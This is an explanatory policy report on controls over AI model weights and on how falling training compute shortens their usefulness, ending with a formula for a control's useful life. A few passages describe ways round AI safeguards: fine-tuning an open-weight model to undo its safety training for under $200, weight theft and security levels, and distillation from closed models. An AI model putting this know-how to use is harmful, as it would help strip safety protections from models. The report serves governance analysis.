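# Falling training costs and how long controls on AI model weights stay useful

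## Model weights, the controls on them and the argument that the controls expire

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training. Anyone who has them, and the code that tells a computer how to use them, can run the model. Governments have begun to consider, and sometimes impose, legal rules on who may receive weights, how developers must store them and whether anyone may publish them. A control on one model's weights does not stop a rival from training an equivalent model, and the computing power needed to do so falls every year. Critics infer that weight controls expire soon after they begin. Whether they are right depends on who the rival is, what the control is for and how quickly an equivalent model appears.

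### Why training is expensive and copying is cheap

The leading models are neural networks, in which many simple processing units pass numbers to one another through layers of connections. A weight is the strength of one connection. Developers train a network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the most demanding stage of training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

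Researchers measure this work as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single sum of the kind a pocket calculator does. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, at around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one such sum every second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

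The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI separately estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for a little over 100 days, and cost $490 million. These figures are uncertain because they rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. They also exclude most of what a developer spends to produce a finished model. Ostrovsky reproduces estimates that final training runs took less than a quarter of the research and development compute budget at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest went on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models.

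Training produces a file of weights. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A file that size takes about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and fits on a portable hard drive.

Running the model falls somewhere between the two. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a model which takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that the largest downloadable models still take substantial compute and expertise to serve and adapt, and that the danger of misuse therefore lies mainly with well-resourced actors. These claims are compatible because a few chips can run one copy for a few users, but serving millions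 of users or running many copies at once takes far more.

### Open-weight and closed-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights do not release the training data and training code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot repeat its training. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send questions and get answers, and some developers also let them pay to adapt the model without receiving the weights.

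A developer can publish closed weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards, because people who have saved the file can repost it even if hosting sites take it down. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that users can bypass a published model's built-in safeguards by training it further. In an experiment cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of compute.

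Paying customers can use a closed model's abilities without holding its weights, so a government that wants to withhold those abilities has to restrict access as well. The United States briefly tried this. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time and switched the models off for everyone. The order reached well beyond weights, since the customers who lost service had never held a copy. By the start of July the department had reversed its decision on Fable 5.

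### The kinds of duty

Under a licensing requirement, anyone who holds a model's weights must get permission before sending them to a foreign person or country. The aim is to keep the model's capabilities from rival states and their companies. A US rule of January 2025 imposed this requirement on certain closed weights but exempted published ones. The essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its title from that gap.

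Storage security guards against theft. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because a thief who takes them gets the result of the whole investment in data, algorithms and compute. The study distinguishes 38 ways of attacking and five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A developer at level 1 can fend off amateurs, one at level 3 can withstand criminal syndicates or dishonest insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state's hackers have made their priority target. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3. If that guess is right, present defences would not stop the thieves with the most to gain. The *International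 AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025.

A ban on publication aims to stop developers from releasing model weights themselves, because release is irreversible and the developer can then neither monitor use nor repair a fault in every copy. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and act later.

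Registration is less demanding. The developer tells the state that a model exists and what it can do, so that the state can track where dangerous capabilities are. China comes closest to a working example, although its requirement applies to services offered to the public, not to weights themselves. Developers there had filed more than 700 large models with the internet regulator by the end of 2025 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*).

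Deletion is the most drastic duty. It is meant to remove a capability that already exists, but it is hard to prove. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights across many chips, along with numerous saved checkpoints, so a state that had destroyed every copy might be unable to prove it. A deletion duty between states that distrust each other therefore depends on the deleting state's word.

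### The argument that controls expire

Parts of the argument appear in several places. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply the mechanism: better hardware and better algorithms lower the cost of training to a given performance, so the number of actors who can do it grows. A compressed version of the conclusion comes from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Suppose that training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Stealing the weights then saves the thief the price of training a GPT-4, and that price has been dropping about fourfold a year. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

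1. A control on weights protects by denying a capability to those who lack the copy.
2. The compute needed to train a model with that capability falls over time.
3. Rivals share in the fall, and they have the compute, data and skill to use it.
4. A model that a rival trains for itself serves the rival as well as the guarded copy would.
5. The time before the rival has such a model is too short to be useful.

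Therefore guarding particular weights achieves little.

Premises 1 to 4 establish only that the protection ends, and it could still last a decade. The word "little" in the conclusion depends entirely on premise 5, which is as much a judgement about usefulness as a measurement. The argument must also be assessed separately for each rival, because premise 3 may be true of one and false of another, such as a state with its own chip industry and a criminal group with a rented server.

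Premise 1 is false of any control that does something other than deny people a capability. Registration gives the state information without denying anyone a capability. A ban on publishing weights does deny a capability, but it also keeps users on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and withdraw a faulty version. The developer has those powers over its own model whatever models its rivals train.

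The fall in compute is well documented, and the estimates Barnett collects range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Premise 2 could still fail in a particular case. A rate measured on one set of tests may not hold for the capability that worried the government. A government could also slow the fall deliberately. The international regime Barnett describes would do this by restricting research that makes training more efficient.

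Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt, because it combines several conditions. One is data: GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* makes the whole mechanism conditional on the actor having enough training data. Another is scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate innovations that help at any size from those that help disproportionately at high compute. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, belongs to the second group; Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* puts its gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. A rival with few chips gets less from such an advance, which is one reason to pair weight controls with export controls on chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,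 think that the two together might let the United States govern frontier development through domestic law alone, "at least in the short term".

Premise 3 could also fail if developers keep their efficiency gains secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how systems trained on small budgets catch up with the best ones, assumes that all gains are shared and acknowledges that this is a simplification. If gains are proprietary, catch-up could slow substantially, though it still happens in the long run as long as some progress is shared across the field. However, a rival catching up only in the long run would not support premise 5.

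Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has the opposite effect. It lets a rival gain some of a closed model's capabilities without access to its weights. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such outputs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Premise 3 is therefore easier to satisfy when a control protects a model's weights but its developer still sells access to its outputs.

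Premise 4 fails when the rival wants one specific model. An attacker looking for flaws in the system an adversary uses would gain more from its exact weights than from another model with the same test scores. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* predicts that running costs will far exceed training costs for heavily used models. Running costs make a stolen copy less valuable, but they don't make a retrained model a better substitute for it, because the thief and the rival who retrains both have to pay them.

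Whether the time is "too short", as premise 5 claims, depends on what it is used for. Six months may be enough to repair a known software flaw but far too little to build a vaccine factory. The premise also treats the control as a single event, whereas a standing rule would cover each new frontier model as it appeared. If efficiency rises tenfold, a result that cost $100 million costs $10 million, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). But a developer who still spends $100 million gets what would have cost $1 billion (the performance effect). According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, large investors may therefore keep a lead even while older capabilities spread. Guarding any one model's weights would become less useful over time, but the rule would still protect newer models.

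According to a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), each additional dollar of training compute buys less improvement than the one before, so models trained on modest budgets approach the best models in performance. If that is right, the lead that a standing rule protects shrinks over time. The rule would still matter if the dangerous capability lay within that lead, and an average score is not enough to tell whether it does.

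### Three claims that critics run together

A weight control *fails at once* if it denies rivals nothing on the day it begins because they can already get something comparable elsewhere. Export-control lawyers call this foreign availability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. By that estimate, the claim that controls fail at once is false for a brand-new frontier model and close to true for one released a year ago. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026. Foreign customers therefore had an alternative, but Graylin and Rosenwasser cite no test on which GLM-5.2 matched the models those customers had lost.

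The numbered argument supports a different claim, that the control *fails after a delay*. Evidence for this claim has to come from rates of efficiency gain and from how long earlier models kept their lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of US chip controls. That is relevant, but it cannot show how wide the gap would have been without the controls.

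A control may also *work and mainly benefit some parties*, such as the firms already at the frontier or the state where they are based. Evidence about markets bears on who benefits. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. People also choose models for price and convenience, so this growth in customers is almost no evidence that Chinese developers have caught up. An article in Just Security forecasts that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would send the world's users to Chinese models.

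A critic who argues that a control fails immediately cannot also argue that it creates a monopoly on the capability, because a monopoly requires that someone be shut out. The critic can still consistently object that the control burdens the developers who obey it, even if it keeps nothing from their rivals.

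## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and for whom

Published estimates of how much the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls each year range from less than twofold to sixtyfold, and the difference compounds. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. After three years of threefold falls, an equally capable model would take about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100 chips could do that in two and a half months at the per-chip speed of xAI's Grok 4 run. After three years of sixtyfold falls, it would take about 5×10²⁰ FLOP, which eight of the same chips could do in just over a day. The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Which one fits a given rival depends on how much compute the rival has and what it can learn from other developers, including from their models' outputs.

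### What algorithmic efficiency measures

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, apart from any change in hardware. Researchers compare two training methods by measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Suppose last year's method takes 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a model that answers 70 per cent of a test's questions correctly, and this year's takes 2.5×10²³. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because it reaches the same score with a quarter of the operations.

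Some methods save more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A developer who needs C FLOP with the old method needs C/f(C) with the new one. In their example, f(10²⁴) is 4, so a run that took 10²⁴ FLOP now takes a quarter as much. If f(10²⁰) were only 1.2, a developer whose run took 10²⁰ FLOP would save only about a sixth. Most published rates are calculated as if f were the same at every size, so they give one number for all developers.

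If the compute needed for a fixed result falls threefold a year, it halves about every seven and a half months, and if it falls tenfold a year, it halves every three and a half months or slightly more.

### Cheaper chips, better data and cheaper use

Training also gets cheaper because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, with most of the growth after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These savings multiply with those from better methods. If methods improve threefold in a year, a developer who can buy the new chips pays about 4.5 times less for the same result, while one limited to old chips by export controls pays about three times less.

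The effect of better training data is harder to separate from that of better algorithms. Compute-equivalent gain counts the operations in a training run, so if cleaner text lets a model learn the same thing in fewer operations, the saving looks like the result of a better algorithm. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for methods and data together. The combined rate is the relevant one for controls on model weights, as long as the rival can get the data.

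The price of using a finished model is separate from the cost of training one, and the headline figures for it show the steepest fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing. The full report, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same trend as a fall of about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. Individual examples can be far steeper. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts that fall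 at roughly 725-fold, which is about 80-fold a year. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

The 13-fold figure does not measure how fast training gets easier, because the price of an answer also falls when chips improve and when competing sellers cut their margins. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. When they included only open-weight models, to remove the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, a fall of about threefold a year remained.

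Training cost and running cost can move in opposite directions. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost more to use, because it wrote much longer answers at a similar price per word (Scher 2025, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*). Models that reason at length before answering shift some of the cost from the developer who trains them to whoever runs them.

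### How researchers made the estimates

The first well-known measurement used image-recognition models. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 of them in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. It also notes that the result depends on the score chosen as the target, a weakness that later work shares. Early models can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better methods seem to save little. They might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

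In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended the idea to language models. They gathered results for hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and compared them by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Their starting point was a standard formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training text grow. The 2024 study let each weight and each piece of text count for more each year, and treated that increase as algorithmic progress. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall per year and a fall of about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

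Ho has since pointed out that this design wrongly assumes all developers have equally good methods in a given year. Parker Whitfill argued that the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes the two advantages hard to separate statistically. Gundlach and colleagues report that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with test scores. Benchmarks come and go, so they first had to put models that had taken different tests on one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability overtakes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. They fitted this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, then related capability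 to training compute F:

capability = k·log(F) + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation use the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so differences in their capability can be attributed to compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

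That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives an estimate of fourfold a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher listed the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them. Scher then used a line through those models, rather than a statistical model, to show how fast the minimum compute fell. Across models released from March 2023 to September 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with more evidence was 57-fold a year, the source of the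 "60×" in the paper's title.

The higher figure depends heavily on one score. At 45 points, the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, and leaving that score out lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, suspected that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that explanation. Shah still considered the method unstable. With only the most reliable compute estimates, the results for individual scores ranged from 1.15-fold to 19,400-fold.

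Scher's and Shah's forecasts were much closer together than their opinions of the method. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had taken an estimated 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Both predicted the least compute that would produce a model with about the same score by 29 September 2026. Scher predicted 1.9×10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall, and Shah predicted 3×10²³ FLOP, about a 13-fold fall. Shah expected the index to overstate how much models had really caught up, but agreed that threefold was too low. The forecast date has passed, so anyone with compute estimates for this year's small models can now check both predictions.

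After reviewing this literature, Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, though Ho said the number might change from day to day. Ho did not go lower because quite different methods all find that it falls severalfold a year. Ho also infers a twofold to fivefold fall a year from a direct comparison, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute.

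### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Result held fixed | Training covered | Central estimate (fall per year) | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Loss | Pre-training only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | Mostly pre-training; distilled models left out | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | Mostly pre-training; distilled models included | 16× median; 20× as overall judgement | 2–200× |
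| Ho | Capability in general | All stages | 10× | 2–50× |

In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Post-training can raise test scores a lot without improving text prediction, so studies based on loss miss these gains. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models got the equivalent of a tenfold compute saving on some science and mathematics tests. Studies based on test scores include such gains, but also the effect of developers training for the test. Scher's index may include that effect, since it gives weight to recent tasks, such as using software tools, for which hardly anyone trained models two years earlier.

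The largest difference is between progress at the frontier and catching up. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, whereas a follower can learn from one through distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the ability of a language model called BERT for 3 per cent of its training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, so the follower seems to have become 30 times as efficient. Distillation can bring a follower up to an existing level of capability, but it does not by itself raise the highest level reached.

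Controls on model weights are meant to hold back followers, so the catch-up rate is the right measure for judging them. But the fast end of that rate assumes that the follower has access to a stronger model. Developers can make that access harder to get. For example, Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

Some of the agreement in this literature is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) treats it as a good sign that three sources give nearly the same rate: the 2024 study, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the threefold figure from *The Price of Progress*. The last figure measures the cost of running models, so it cannot confirm an estimate of the cost of training them.

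If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two networks have such similar designs. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better training data. Developers once trained on barely sorted web pages, but they now filter their text heavily and have models write more of it, aimed at the tasks they care about.

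Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and comparing the scores. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while moving to the newer recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Both changes together cut it only about 15-fold, rather than the 44-fold expected if the two savings multiplied. The combined saving works out to 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate in the 2024 study. Patel and Han give several reasons why this estimate might be too low, including that some improvements help only larger models. They also suspect that clean data helps small models more, because they have less capacity to absorb bad data.

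This mostly helps a rival with little compute, because anyone can download the collections that Patel and Han used. The newest data is harder to get. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. To benefit from such data, a rival must pay for its own or train on the outputs of models that learned from it.

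### Whether a small developer gets the same gains

If every improvement saved the same proportion of compute at every size, premise 3 of the argument that controls expire would require only that rivals know the methods. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to reproduce the 2024 study's 22,000-fold gain in their own experiments. They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components one at a time for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. With all its modern components, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the design that transformers replaced, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. The total stayed under 100 times even when they added other papers' estimates for improvements they could not test.

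Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the amount of compute. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from 8-fold for an easy target to 29-fold for a harder one. When they extended this trend to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold came from a change in how developers divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. Early advice favoured larger models, until researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that model size and training text should grow in step, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The remaining innovations contributed another 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculate shares from their logarithms, and the two changes that depend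 on scale account for 88 per cent.

The same calculation at 10¹⁶ FLOP gives a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. That follows from their numbers, but one H100 chip can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 20 seconds. A server with eight of these chips performs about 10²² FLOP in a month, close to the level at which the full 3,360-fold gain appears. A group with one such server therefore already has enough compute to benefit from transformers and Chinchilla scaling. Scale dependence would put such a group at a disadvantage only if the next large improvement requires, say, 10²⁵ FLOP to take effect.

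The figures for large models are also extrapolated across several orders of magnitude of compute. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope were a quarter larger or smaller than they measured, but the exact multiples could shift.

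Their work gives a second reason to distrust historical rates. The rates depend on the method used as the baseline. One example is a series of ever larger models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, simply because the models keep growing, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. Every serious rival already uses transformers, so none can gain again by switching from LSTMs. The average rate for 2012 to 2023 may therefore overstate what a rival will gain from better network designs next year.

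This objection doesn't apply to Scher's estimate, which starts in 2023, when the leading models were already transformers, and follows models that used less and less compute. Its gains must have other sources, probably data, distillation and post-training, and partly training for the tests. But the firms that made these small models were mostly large. Alibaba and OpenAI could run many experiments and use their own larger models as teachers, and the compute figure for the final training run includes none of that. A rival with only enough compute for the final run might not have been able to produce a comparable model.

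Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar division between innovations by testing them on two small versions of GPT-2, with 50 million and 110 million weights. Two methods that they class as dependent on compute, both of which simplify how a transformer relates words to one another, made the smaller model less efficient, with compute-equivalent gains of 0.67 and 0.52. In the larger model, both gains were close to 1, the break-even point. A package of three improvements that they class as independent of compute gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, so even these gains varied with model size. Because the models were small and training stopped long before they had finished learning, the experiment shows little more than that scale can matter.

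Sanderson and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as a practical example. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened for export to China. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million hours on H100s and performed no better. Sanderson and colleagues infer that chip controls cannot stop all progress. Josephson, a co-author, added in a newsletter for Epoch AI that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale. The case shows what a company with thousands of chips can do under export controls, but it is weak evidence of what a group with a few dozen could do.

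### Who can develop new methods

A rival that cannot copy a method might invent an equivalent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute that takes. It lists 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how many operations the experiments used and how powerful the hardware was. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, although researchers still needed many chips to test some of them.

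Barnett then estimates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or more than eight H100 chips. He concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow the development of algorithms in rival states, which already have far more hardware than this. However, among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the compute required rose about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which is too much for a single server but feasible for a company with a thousand chips.

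Barnett counted the experiments that researchers reported, but not the failures that came before or the later work that confirmed an idea in large models. That confirmation may take the most compute. As the GPT-2 experiments suggest, a method that works at scale can look useless in a small test, so a researcher with few chips may discard it. Josephson therefore argues that access to large amounts of compute gives a real advantage in research. The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can run tests at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips.

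Both could be right about different rivals. A poor rival would struggle to discover an innovation as important as the transformer and to recognize its importance. Copying one is much easier, because somebody else has already paid to show that it works. Barnett's list suggests that developers copy a lot. Of the 17 innovations he traced in DeepSeek-V3, only five came from DeepSeek, and he thinks even that count is too high because developers tend to cite themselves.

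### How unpublished methods spread

Barnett could list only published methods, and leading companies now keep many of theirs secret. Methods are harder to keep secret than weights, because someone may be able to explain the idea behind a training method in a conversation. The weights of a large model fill a terabyte or more, and a company can watch for a transfer of that size.

Staff who change employers take what they know with them. A contract can forbid them to take documents but can hardly stop them from remembering which experiments failed. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Hiring mainly helps companies and states that can offer attractive jobs. A criminal group is unlikely to hire someone from a frontier laboratory, though it can wait until another developer publishes the same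 idea. Even a partial leak, such as a rumour that a competitor has succeeded with a certain approach, can save a rival from trying the alternatives, and Scher notes that merely showing a capability to be possible encourages others to pursue it.

Companies can also discover the same improvements independently. Josephson quotes Amodei as writing that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of this kind, often worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and very occasionally 10-fold. If several companies are finding them at once, a company that keeps one secret delays the others only until they find it themselves. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute, although OpenAI had not published its method. Ho thinks that fast general progress explains part of this, and that distillation may explain some of the rest, so we can't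 tell from this case how quickly the method alone would have spread.

None of these studies measures how long methods stay secret. If every method reaches a rival after the same delay, the rival starts later, but its compute requirement falls as fast as everyone else's. That decline slows only if the delays grow longer or some methods never arrive. Secrecy would therefore slow it most in years when companies are becoming more secretive, as they have been since the early 2020s.

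### A range for a rival with much less compute

A defensible estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 2-fold to 15-fold a year for a rival with at least a server or two of modern chips but far less compute than the frontier developers. The rate within that range depends mostly on whether the rival can train on the outputs of stronger models.

For a rival limited to published methods and public data, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2 to 6 a year, the lower part of the range. Patel and Han estimate 1.57 from very small models, and Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives about 2.1 at larger scale. Both leave out post-training, so 2 is a cautious lower bound. The Rosetta Stone paper's estimate of 6 is a reasonable upper bound because it excludes distilled models but includes whatever secret methods and data the frontier developers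 had. For a rival that can distil, the factor is nearer 10 or 15, close to Ho's best guess, Shah's forecast and Scher's median. The case for 60 depends too much on a single score.

The range applies to the compute in a successful final run. A rival also needs compute for experiments and failed runs, which are a greater burden for a developer with few chips. For a rival that can buy new chips at the market price, the cost in dollars falls somewhat faster, by about 3-fold to 22-fold a year. Over two years, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 4 at the bottom of the compute range and by a factor of 225 at the top, so how long a control stays useful depends heavily on which rate is assumed.

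Training new models on a fixed compute budget would narrow the range more than further analysis of old models. Researchers could choose a budget that a modest rival could afford, such as 10²³ FLOP, and train models with the best public methods and data of each year since 2023, once with the outputs of stronger models and once without. Repeating this at several smaller budgets would let them convert differences in score into savings in compute. For a fair comparison, they would need new test questions on the capability that a government wants to control and a fixed limit on answer length. Ho calls for tests at larger scale and better measurements of post-training, and Patel and Han also call for larger tests. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of what Grok 4 cost, one run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $100,000, so a few dozen would cost a few million dollars.

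## Calculating how long a weight control lasts

The useful life of a control on model weights is the time from when the guarded model is first trained until a given rival can get an equivalent without the guarded weights. It applies to one capability and one rival, so the same control can last longer against one rival than another.

### The formula

A first estimate needs four numbers. C is the compute that trained the guarded model, and B is the compute that the rival could put into a training run at that date. Each year the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor a, and the rival's compute grows by a factor k. After t years the rival therefore needs C/a^t and has B × k^t. It catches up after T years, when the two amounts are equal:

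C/a^T = B × k^T

Moving a to one side and B to the other gives C/B = (a × k)^T. Taking logarithms then gives the useful life:

T = ln(C/B) / ln(a × k)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, and a rival has 1,000 similar chips for the same length of time. The gap, C/B, is 100. If the rival never gets more compute, k is 1. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of AI compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, so k is about 2.5 if the rival's compute grows as fast as the world's.

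| Yearly fall in the compute needed (a) | T if the rival's compute stays the same (k = 1) | T if it grows 2.5-fold a year (k = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |

A rival that rents chips on a fixed budget falls between the two columns. Chip performance per dollar grows by about 49 per cent a year, so the rival's k is about 1.5 and T is 3.1, 1.7 or 1.0 years.

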